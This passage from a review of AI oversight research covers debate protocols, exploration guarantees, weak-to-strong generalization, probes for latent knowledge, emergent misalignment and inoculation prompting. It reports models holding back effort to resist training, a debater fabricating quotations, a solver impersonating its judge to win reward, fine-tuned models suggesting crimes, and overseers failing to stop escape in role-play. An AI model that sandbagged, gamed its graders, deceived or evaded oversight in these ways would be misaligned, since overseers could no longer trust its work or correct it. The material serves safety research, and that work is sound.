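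A model that holds back defeats the guarantee because the 0.1% applies only to debaters that play close to their best. Continued training doesn't fix this, since it too can reward only what the model tries. Scores level off whether the model has mastered the game or is holding back, so the developers have to ask which kind of model their training produced. Inductive-bias researchers study that question, which a protocol was supposed to make less important.

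*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) reports that models deliberately trained to resist further training could do so selectively. It also reports that current frontier models sometimes reason explicitly about holding back when they know enough about their training. These results make the failure plausible but don't show that ordinary training produces it.

The safety case therefore needs what Buhl and colleagues call an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the model isn't passing up much reward. They prefer this to looking for scheming, which is hard to define. The guarantee would also be evidence against collusion, because a debater that doesn't point out its opponent's mistake gives up the reward for doing so. But it is much less useful if the reward is unreliable.

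Buhl and colleagues don't know how to get such a guarantee. They suggest, among other things, continuing to train one debater while the other stays fixed. If the fixed debater's score hardly falls, it probably wasn't playing below its ability. Developers could also take many attempts from a model they trust, keep the best, and use the improvement to estimate how much a model should gain from more training. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect to need new methods that examine a network's internals as well. Some of their suggestions come from interpretability and singular learning theory, a mathematical approach to how networks learn.

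A commenter on UK AISI's post thought this moved much of the original problem into the exploration guarantee. Suppose the model knows a password that the developers could check but would never guess. If the password has 12 random letters, there are about 95 quadrillion possibilities, so training will almost never reward the right one by chance. A complete guarantee would have to ensure that the model reveals the password anyway. The commenter thought this was almost as hard as eliciting arbitrary knowledge, and cited the ELK report.

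The same commenter thought developers could probably deal with some cases of exploration hacking, up to some level of capability. Developers would still have to decide when to stop looking. The commenter expected debaters to keep improving with further training, in which case developers could never tell from the scores that the debaters were close enough to their best.

The need for exploration guarantees favours research on what training selects. The paper with the most detailed argument for debate describes the lack of these guarantees as a major gap, which is expected to be filled partly with tools from that research.

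### Correct answers that serve another aim

A low error rate may also not help, because harmful answers can be correct. Pfau (2025), in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, describes a model whose answers are all reasonable when people look at them individually, but which consistently steers researchers away from a promising direction it knows about. If many answers score equally well, the reward doesn't determine which one the model gives.

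*Unexploitable search*, a follow-up to the sketch by the same team, proposes a game to make the model choose among such answers at random. Bob secretly picks a test that marks some answers as bad, and Alice then answers the question. She wins if her answer passes. If it fails, Bob wins only if he can produce an answer that passes and scores about as well as hers. Alice doesn't know the test, so she does best by spreading her answers widely.

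With unlimited computing power and a reward that counts every answer as either good or not, Alice is equally likely to give any of the good answers. The proposal assumes that every harmful answer has a harmless one near it with a similar score, so at least half of Alice's answers are harmless. If a plan needs 20 harmful answers in a row, and her choices are independent, it succeeds at most about once in a million attempts. But up to half of her answers could still be harmful, which is far too many if a single answer can do serious damage.

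A commenter didn't see how to extend the idea so that nearly all the answers are harmless, rather than half. One of the proposal's authors replied that in low-stakes settings it may be enough to stop the model from pursuing the same hidden aim across many questions. He or she doubted that the assumptions needed for high stakes would hold. The authors also don't know how well the game works with realistic limits on computing.

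The commenter would instead penalize the model for departing from how a careful person would continue the same work. This regularizer pushes the model towards answers that people might have chosen. The author objected that the penalty requires a fresh supply of human work and becomes a bottleneck once the model surpasses people. Both accept that rewarding correct answers isn't enough and propose ways to influence which correct answers training selects.

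### When one error is too many

In a high-stakes setting, a single action could do irreversible harm, for instance by letting a model escape. The claim that a few errors can't do much damage is then false by definition, and the claim about continued training fails because retraining comes after the harm. Developers therefore need confidence in how the model will behave the first time it has a dangerous opportunity. The essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* calls this "generalization without room for mistakes", since developers can't safely test the behaviour they care about most.

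Ordinary testing can't provide this confidence for very rare errors. To be 95% confident that an error rate is below one in a million, a developer needs about 3 million independent tests with no errors. Even then, a model that takes 10 million actions could still make about 10 errors. The tests must also resemble real use so closely that the model can't tell the difference. This is one reason ARC and others have tried to estimate the probability of rare behaviour from a network's internals.

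One way Buhl and colleagues hope to extend their argument to high stakes is to apply something like continued training to the actions a model proposes, before it carries any of them out. Developers would have the model generate many candidates and keep the error rate among them low, which would further reduce the expected harm. For example, if developers carried out an action only when three independent candidates supported it, and each was wrong 0.1% of the time, all three would be wrong once in a billion times. But a model that chooses where to fail could make all three wrong together. Buhl and colleagues think this proposal might restore the claim about the error rate, but only partly restore the claim about harm. UK AISI's agenda similarly suggests averaging over many outputs, so that nobody acts on a single answer.

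Buhl and colleagues also hope that the evidence gathered for the low-stakes argument will support more than that argument. To detect exploration hacking, researchers may develop a way to find the circumstances in which a model would behave badly. Developers could use the same method to build training data that closely resembles real use, which would leave fewer surprises after release. They also find it plausible that judges make fewer mistakes about severe errors than about trivial ones, so the remaining 0.1% might not matter. They are "far from confident" in these ideas.

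High-stakes uses therefore favour inductive-bias research more clearly than the low-stakes argument does. UK AISI funds work on both oversight protocols and inductive bias. *Learning Theory*, its list of open research problems, includes how to limit what a model can do in the remaining error cases and which training methods and network designs bias models towards helpful rather than deceptive behaviour. UK AISI attributes a model's behaviour on new kinds of input to these biases rather than to how well the model scored in training.

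## Do oversight protocols help weak judges in practice?

Continued training reinforces good answers only if the judge can recognize them, so the case for protocols depends on how much they improve a weak judge's verdicts. Researchers have mostly tested this with debate, on questions whose answers they already know. Debate helped judges in early experiments, but those judges lacked information that the debaters had. A person overseeing a superhuman system might see all the evidence but lack the skill to assess it, and debate has been less reliable for judges with that limitation.

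### When the judge lacks information

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked people hard questions about science-fiction stories they hadn't read. One debater argued for the right answer and another for a wrong one. Both had read the story and could quote short passages from it, which the software verified as genuine. Twelve of the 19 participants came from New York University's debate team.

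The baseline was consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. It imitates the worst case of RLHF, where a rater can judge what is true only from what the model says. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage over consultancy.

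In 46% of the judges' errors in human debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In human consultancies, 52% of errors happened because the consultant obscured the evidence. Michael and colleagues expect debate's advantage to grow as AI systems get better at arguing, because more skilled debaters should miss less and more skilled consultants should obscure more.

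Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as the debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time with a debate, compared with 60% without one, and weaker models acting as judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48%. Judges were also more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, training the debaters to win raised judge accuracy by 4 percentage points.

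In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues collected, the judge started out nearly undecided, giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. A debater could then change the judge's mind by quoting the right passage, which the judge could understand as well as anyone.

When a judge can see a whole program but can't tell whether it works, a critic can only offer more reasoning, which the judge has to assess with the same limited ability that made the program hard to judge. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) compared debate with letting the judge answer alone. Debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but gave mixed results on other tasks. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned an answer to defend. Stronger debaters made judges more accurate, though by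 less than in earlier experiments.

The SmartVault's owner is worse off than either of these judges, because the predictor has information that the owner lacks but can't supply it as a certified quotation.

### When the judge lacks skill

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested the harder case in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. The judge saw a programming problem or logic puzzle and a stronger model's solution. In debate, a critic chose whether to agree with the solution and argued for its choice. In consultancy, the model defended its solution without a critic. Neither model had to defend an answer it judged incorrect, so consultancy was a tougher baseline here than when the consultant lies half the time.

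The table shows the gain from debate over consultancy in points of macro-F1, a score out of 100 that weights a judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions equally.

| Task | Debater (share solved alone) | Judge (share solved alone) | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 7.3 or 14.0, depending on the prompt |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
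| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 |

Debate clearly helped three of the five judges and had no measurable effect on the other two. The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain the difference. Debate helped with the two larger Qwen models, which are only 8.5 points apart, but not with the two smaller ones, which are 13.2 points apart.

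Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairs where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once the critic had spoken. They treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs.

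Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. In the successful pairs, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right solutions it rejected barely changed. This would be useful in training, since a model that earns reward for a wrong solution learns to produce more like it.

A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds made no measurable difference. Debates can therefore be short, which helps when reviewing resources are limited. However, the theoretical case for debate depends on following a disagreement through many steps until it reaches something the judge can settle. These results are evidence that a good critic helps, but not that a many-step debate greatly extends what a judge can evaluate.

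### People and AI models as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro and colleagues compared human judges with the weak AI models that usually stand in for them. They wrote 100 questions on scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, and chose participants so that about half started with a false general belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of at most 100 words each.

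| Judge and protocol | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

People gained 16 points from debate, but they started well below chance, so switching to random guesses would have gained them almost 9. After the debate they were still wrong on about two questions in five. The AI judges started with far more knowledge, and debate made some of them worse. (The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 after debate was not statistically significant, but the one for Gemma was.)

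Carro and colleagues also asked some participants a related question that the debate hadn't covered. For example, someone who had read about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s might be asked whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight. These participants were right 58.4% of the time. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit transfers, but the margin of error runs from 49% to 67%, so the participants could have been guessing.

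Judges who had read a debate on a question answered it correctly 61.3% of the time, and 75.0% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Developers could train only on the confident verdicts, as Radhakrishnan suggested, but they would have to discard nearly three-quarters of all verdicts, and the questions they kept might well be the easier ones.

AI judges are sometimes more accurate than people. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used claims about COVID-19, debate raised people's accuracy by 6.9 points and consultancy lowered it by 1.3. AI judges with assigned personas reached 78.5% after debate, compared with 70.1% for the people they imitated. Developers can't assume that results from one kind of judge apply to the other.

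### Training against a weak judge

A judge that is accurate about a model's current answers may become much less accurate once the model learns what the judge rewards. A Google DeepMind team tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* by training a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The team knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

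In the baseline, the model played Alice, who solved a problem. Her reward was the fraction of eight judge votes that accepted her solution. In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who criticized the solution and received the remaining fraction as his reward.

On new problems, Alice's accuracy peaked at 72.6% in the baseline and 74.7% with debate. Training directly on the right answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and direct training.

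Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising after the peak while her accuracy fell. She learned to write comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training she did this in about 90% of her solutions. With Bob, her accuracy stayed near its peak. Developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training, so this stability could matter more than the extra two points.

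In early debate training experiments without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The team thinks debate training will lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. A limit of 50 to 150 words prevented judge hacking in this case, but it can also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle flaw.

The team told Bob to be an "honest broker" and to confirm correct solutions, but these instructions made little difference. He received more reward when Alice lost, and by late in training he rarely conceded. When the team weakened the judge further, Bob invented quotations from Alice's work. One network played both Alice and Bob, so the training that improved its maths also taught it to fabricate evidence. The team leaves the effect of debate training on deception in general to future work.

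In their runs with only 20% of the problems, skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than skill at maths did. They suggest this is because the judge makes the same exploitable errors on many problems, while each problem needs its own mathematics. If this holds more widely, a small number of exploitable questions in training could affect how a model behaves on many others. Protocol designers would need to remove those questions, but predicting how far the effect spreads requires research on generalization.

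Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied the same problem in 2026 without training a model. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, then used a weak judge's scores to select among them. On programming questions, selecting solutions that the judge scored highly raised their win rate but lowered their accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the drop in accuracy. Selecting stronger critiques as well made no measurable difference.

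The two teams disagree about whether the critic has to improve along with the solver. Google DeepMind's preliminary tests with a fixed critic did no better than the baseline, and the team considers it essential to train the two together. Arcadia Alignment found that a fixed critic was good enough on most questions. But its method may not test the critic hard enough, since it picks the best of a few samples for each question and can't find a trick that works on every question. Its main experiments also covered only 28 questions, and a further round of rebuttal lowered accuracy on formal proofs.

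### As the gap widens

These judges were usually only one model size or generation behind the model they judged. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated what would happen with wider gaps. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If one player has d more points than another, the weaker player's chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400))

so a player who is 400 points behind wins about 1 game in 11. Engels and colleagues took each model's general ability from Chatbot Arena, where users compare chatbots' answers. They then gave it separate ratings as an overseer and as an opponent in four games.

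| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success with a general gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater with the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden malicious change in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

In debate, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters gained no advantage over the judge because their opponents were equally strong. This is encouraging if the debaters compete, but Engels and colleagues did not consider debaters who cooperate to deceive the judge. The debate figure is hard to compare with the others because a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time.

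The estimates are for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which checks an even stronger one. Leike's levels and other forms of recursive oversight rely on a similar chain. Smaller steps between models make each check more likely to succeed, but the chain only works if all of them do.

One of the examples in the paper has a 500-point gap in general ability. The game favours the overseer, so the stronger system leads by only 300 points in the game itself. Using the paper's formula:

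| Number of steps | Overseer's rating relative to the opponent's at each step | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 behind | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 50 behind | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | 33 ahead | 55% | 16% |
| 4 | 75 ahead | 61% | 14% |

Even with two steps, the best choice, oversight fails more than 80% of the time. A protocol that gave the overseer a larger advantage at every step could lower that rate. But the ratings come from simple games between models that often have similar training, so they are more useful for comparing strategies than for predicting how well people could oversee a superhuman system.

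### Flaws that neither debater can find

Obfuscated arguments can defeat debate even if both debaters are very capable. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) describe how a dishonest debater can build one. The debater splits a question into parts so that exactly one part has a wrong answer, and finding that part would take an infeasible amount of computation. One of their examples is testing whether a number is prime.

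Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two different 300-digit primes. A number that isn't prime must have a prime factor no larger than its square root. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Only one of these ten claims is false.

Bob can quickly show that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method would find them in a reasonable time. He therefore has to guess which range to challenge. If Alice splits that range into ten and the debate continues in the same way, his chance of guessing correctly in all four rounds is 1 in 10,000. Alice can do this without knowing where the factor is herself.

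In this example the judge could run the quick test too, but many questions have no such test. The judge also cannot side with Bob whenever he insists there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument.

In prover-estimator debate, the protocol the safety case relies on, Bob only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true. Alice then chooses a part and argues that his estimate is too high or too low. In the prime example, Bob can give each range a 90% chance of containing no factor. These estimates reflect that one claim in ten is false, and Alice can't reliably show that any of them is too high or too low because the ranges look equally likely to her too. If all ten claims were true and she could support them, she could choose any one and show that 90% was too low.

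The protocol can fail when small errors in Bob's estimates compound. Suppose Alice has a sound argument with 1,000 steps, all of which must be true. Bob gives each step a 99.9% chance of being true. If he treats the steps as independent, he puts the chance that they are all true at 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so he rejects the conclusion. His estimate for each step is only 0.1 percentage points too low, and Alice may be unable to demonstrate an error that small.

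This is why the protocol is limited to questions whose answers are stable when the estimates change slightly. A forecast that rests on many separate lines of evidence might meet this assumption, because it would survive some doubt about each. A long proof may fail to meet it, and the earlier tree of 10,000 facts would also fail if a single false fact were enough to overturn the conclusion. In those cases, an honest debater would have to find a more stable argument for the same answer, if one exists.

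Prover-estimator debate is a stronger reason to research protocols than the earlier theory was, because it addresses a known way for an honest debater to lose. But nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments, and the experiments with short critiques don't test this. Arcadia Alignment plans to look for protocols that encourage models to split problems into simpler claims.

### Beyond the judge's accuracy

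In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, who led the 2023 experiments with human debaters, says that researchers have shown that supervisors can become more accurate, but that the goal is to train more accurate models. Google DeepMind's experiment measures the trained model, but on new problems from the same collection as its training problems. Arcadia Alignment's method selects answers to one question at a time, so it can't show what a model would carry over from one question to another.

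None of these experiments shows how a model trained with debate would answer questions that the debate couldn't settle. Researchers could begin to measure this by training a model on questions that a weak judge can settle with help, then scoring it on questions that the judge still gets wrong but whose answers the researchers know. They would also need to train a comparison model on correct labels for the same training questions, to tell whether a poor result came from errors in the judge's verdicts or from the way the model generalized.

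Michael also argues that a complete solution to debate wouldn't solve alignment, because overseers don't know how to reward good answers to questions about the right thing to do. He is replying to people who reason that debate makes a model truthful, and that a truthful model will answer such questions correctly if we ask.

Suppose a company director asks an AI system for the plan that will make the company grow fastest. A debate might correctly identify that plan, but the director may also want to keep the staff and have forgotten to say so. Michael calls the difference between what people ask for and what they want the "specification gap". An overseer who rewards the system for following instructions can't see this gap.

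Developers could instead let a system's users judge its behaviour during training. But users want different things, and a debater has to know what a particular user values to raise the arguments that matter to them. Developers would also need a model of the judge to do this at scale. Michael thinks they could agree on reasonable standards of evidence for such a model to apply, but not on one set of preferences.

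Michael considers it a bigger problem that people are often wrong about what they want. The director might regret the growth after getting it, or might want it only because the system was persuasive. Michael calls this the idealization gap and says we have no idea how to close it. He proposes experiments in which a person states what they want, reflects on it with an AI system's help, and later judges whether the revised version is better. He admits that a system could manipulate the person into judging it better.

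Michael's argument is weaker against using debate only for technical research, as in the debate safety case, where the company asks its model no questions about values. The argument also applies to work on inductive bias, because even if a direct translator told the director exactly what each plan would do, the director would still have to know which outcome to want.

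## Can researchers predict and steer how models generalize?

Research on oversight protocols gives developers better labels, which they can use immediately. To compete for the same funding, research on inductive bias has to produce something equally practical. It could let developers predict before training how a model will answer questions they can't check, or let them change those answers. Explaining misbehavior only after it happens is much less useful.

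### Strong students with weak supervisors

OpenAI ran the best-known experiments on this in 2023. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new questions, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it could do. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the measure that Lang and colleagues later used for debate:

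PGR = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy trained on correct labels (the ceiling) 80%, the student has closed 15 points of a 20-point gap, so the PGR is 75%.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computation as the smallest.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Technique that helped |
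|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | A bonus for confident answers, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% at the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | A chain of models of increasing size |
| Preferences between chatbot answers | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the conversations without the ratings |

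The bonus is a regularizer that rewards the student for keeping its own answer when it differs from the label. It works if the student's answers are already more accurate than its supervisor's, and on a few datasets it had little effect or did some harm. None of the techniques worked in every setting. The results were worst on chatbot preferences, the task most like the one overseers face.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why the results may be too optimistic. First, the students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they had copied some mistakes, although larger students copied fewer. Second, GPT-4's earlier training had not taught it to predict a small model's mistakes, whereas future models will have learned from vast amounts of human writing and will probably be very good at predicting human mistakes. The experiments therefore made the human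 simulator much harder to learn than it would be in practice.

The other reason is that GPT-4 had probably read many of the answers, for instance in online discussions of simple science questions. To check how much this mattered, Burns and colleagues used an old image classifier to supervise a newer model trained on unlabeled images. The PGR was still between 40% and 60%, so prior exposure to the answers can't fully explain the results.

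Later work has found clearer limits. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that, in image experiments, the PGR falls steadily as the gap between supervisor and student widens. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) found that the student often does worse than its supervisors when the kind of data changes. The paper's method, which learns how much to trust each of several weak models, beat the alternatives by more than 30% on such data. *Trust Functions* notes that students trained by weak supervisors still lag behind students trained on correct labels.

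Mathematicians can now explain part of the effect. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student's error is lower than its supervisor's by at least the amount the two disagree. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the student differs from it by 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. If the student predicts its supervisor perfectly, the theorem guarantees no improvement. The paper also traces the main limits to the supervisor and the training objective, and concludes that the supervisor must itself generalize well and its confidence must match its accuracy. This is a reason to improve the supervisor, as oversight protocols try to do, as well as the student.

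### Reading the truth from a model that gives false answers

A high PGR doesn't show whether the student learned the truth or something that usually agrees with it. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models for which the two differ. Each model answers correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and makes a systematic mistake when it contains the name Bob. In the addition task, for example, the mistake is to add one to the first digit of the sum, so when the prompt contains Bob, the model accepts 34 + 25 = 69 and rejects 59. The researchers trained eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 quirky models.

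Mallen and colleagues then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. They used only Alice's easy questions for training, where the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give. A probe could therefore learn to detect either the correct answer or the model's upcoming answer, much as the SmartVault's reporter could learn to translate or to simulate. They tested the probes on Bob's hard questions, where the two answers differ.

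A probe's score is how often it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. A probe that had learned Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts scored 0.87. The best tested probe scored 0.79, which recovers about three-quarters of the gap between those two scores. When the questions were no harder than the training ones, the best method recovered 89% of the gap.

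Probes on the middle layers of the network mostly tracked the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to output. Mallen and colleagues therefore suggest using the earliest layer where a probe does nearly as well on its training questions as a probe on the best layer. A developer could follow this rule without knowing the answers to any hard questions. The choice of layer acts as an inductive bias, which here favoured probes that track the truth.

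The choice of method also mattered. CCS, the search for opposite signals mentioned earlier, rarely tracked the model's output, but it was less accurate and recovered only 54% of the gap. Because it needs no labels, it could in principle learn from Bob's questions too, but including them reduced the recovery to 15%. When Mallen and colleagues varied the wording of the prompts for one 7-billion-parameter model, the share CCS recovered fell from 67% to zero, while the best supervised probe only fell from 87% to 83%.

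They also trained a detector only on Alice's easy questions to flag anything unusual. The best version distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95. This is a simple form of the detector ARC wants for identifying outputs that look good for the wrong reasons.

However, quirky models are probably an easy case. They had just learned to give the right answers for Alice, so the truth was readily available, and most of Bob's mistakes follow simple rules. A person fooled by doctored footage makes mistakes that are much harder to describe. The probes also had to separate the truth from what the model would say, which is a different task from separating it from what a human would believe.

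### From easy questions to hard ones

Experiments on easy-to-hard generalization remove the false labels but still test models on harder questions than they were trained on. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* used six measures of difficulty based on people, such as school grade, and one based on a model's own loss. Models trained on easy questions sometimes did as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. Collecting easy data could even be better, because hard data costs more and contains more mistakes.

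Later results are less favourable. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) measures difficulty by how models perform and finds that training only on easy questions, or only on hard ones, generalizes to other levels to a limited extent. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) reports that a 7-billion-parameter maths model did worse when it had to generalize from easy to hard problems or from hard to easy ones. However, *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* cites evidence that reward models can generalize from easy to hard data even where the models that write the answers don't. This would help overseers, who could train a reward model on easy work and use it to train the answer-writing model on hard work.

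Part of the disagreement may come from the measures of difficulty, since a question from a later school grade isn't necessarily harder for a language model. Overseers care about how hard an answer is to check, which none of these measures captures.

### Bad advice about cars

Emergent misalignment is a more direct test of which policy training selects. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chatbots (trained them further on a small set of examples) to write insecure code. At least two policies fit such data. The model could write insecure code and otherwise behave as before, or it could become malicious in general.

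Training often selected the second. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models began to give toxic answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code, and that OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct were the most affected. Neither secure code nor insecure code that the data presented as educational had this effect, so the same kind of output led to different behaviour depending on its apparent purpose.

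*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, extended the experiment to wrong advice in eight subjects, with 6,000 questions in each. All the wrong-advice datasets caused broad misalignment, while correct advice on the same subjects did not. For example, a version of GPT-4o that had learned to give incorrect advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when a user asked how to make money quickly. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model, even though it received only a score for each answer. Wang and colleagues infer that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already contains some representation of it.

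They looked for this representation with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activity into many components, some of which match recognizable concepts. One component was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. Their explanation is that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of characters from its training text. A villain is more likely to give bad advice about cars, so training on such advice can reduce the loss by strengthening the villain character, which also strengthens the villain's other behaviour.

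Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar components in four open models. Strengthening a single component caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text that activated these components, and found stories about villains and domination.

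This work also answers the earlier complaint that inductive bias concerns properties far below the level of scheming, because the bias here is towards a whole character. The villain component can also give developers some warning. It became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while behavioural tests still showed no misalignment. Misalignment appeared in those tests at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. However, Wang and colleagues knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, and they acknowledge that an unknown kind would be harder to find.

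### Why the general policy wins

Developers probably can't avoid the broad result by making small changes to the training schedule. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, cite work by Soligo and colleagues that found the general policy much easier to reach than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability. Zhang and colleagues tried to reach the narrow policy by changing how the learning rate (the size of each training step) rose and fell as they trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice. They found no run that fitted the data as well as another but behaved clearly better elsewhere.

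They had more success at predicting which questions the damage would affect. They could use the model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning to predict 20–50% of the variation in how harmless its answers would be afterwards. They had to fit this prediction to other questions for which they already had results, so the method can extend measurements to new questions but can't replace them.

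Some of the other findings are less certain. Wang and colleagues reported that about 120 examples of secure code were enough to make a misaligned GPT-4o behave well again. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw a similarly rapid recovery in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and it seemed to protect the model from later bad data. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the recovered model again.

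Ordinary data can also suppress the effect. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of the training examples were bad advice and half were normal conversations. Only one of six models became significantly misaligned, at a rate of 18%. In OpenAI's experiments, a smaller share of bad health advice was enough to cause misalignment. The two studies used different models and different benign data, and nobody could have predicted which difference would matter.

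### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, developers ask for the bad behaviour during training and stop asking afterwards. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first tried this on a harmless example. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned both habits. They then put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example. When they removed the instruction after training, the model answered in English, often in capitals. When the training instruction was about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish and hardly ever used capitals.

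For emergent misalignment, the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the broad misalignment caused by three datasets, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour. One of the datasets contained no harmful content, only odd artistic tastes such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. A similar instruction that didn't mention the bad behaviour had no such benefit.

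Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the training answers less surprising. A model that has been told to be malicious can produce bad code without becoming more malicious, so training changes its general character less. The same idea explains why insecure code in an educational setting was harmless. They tested the idea by teaching a smaller model that a character called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. An instruction that relied on these associations worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned them.

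Wichers and colleagues, in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that the more strongly an instruction brings out the bad behaviour before training, the less of that behaviour remains after training. Developers can therefore compare instructions and choose one before they train anything. This is perhaps the best example so far of knowledge about generalization that developers can use.

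Inoculation has side effects, though. The instruction about Spanish also made GPT-4.1 worse at learning to write in capitals. Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment, even though they had never used those words in training. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) warns that harmless prompts resembling the inoculation can have the same effect on a model that passes the standard tests. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that other common remedies can hide misalignment in the same way. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the instruction with a removable set of weights that carry the unwanted trait. The basic version suppressed that trait strongly but preserved less of the wanted trait than an instruction did.

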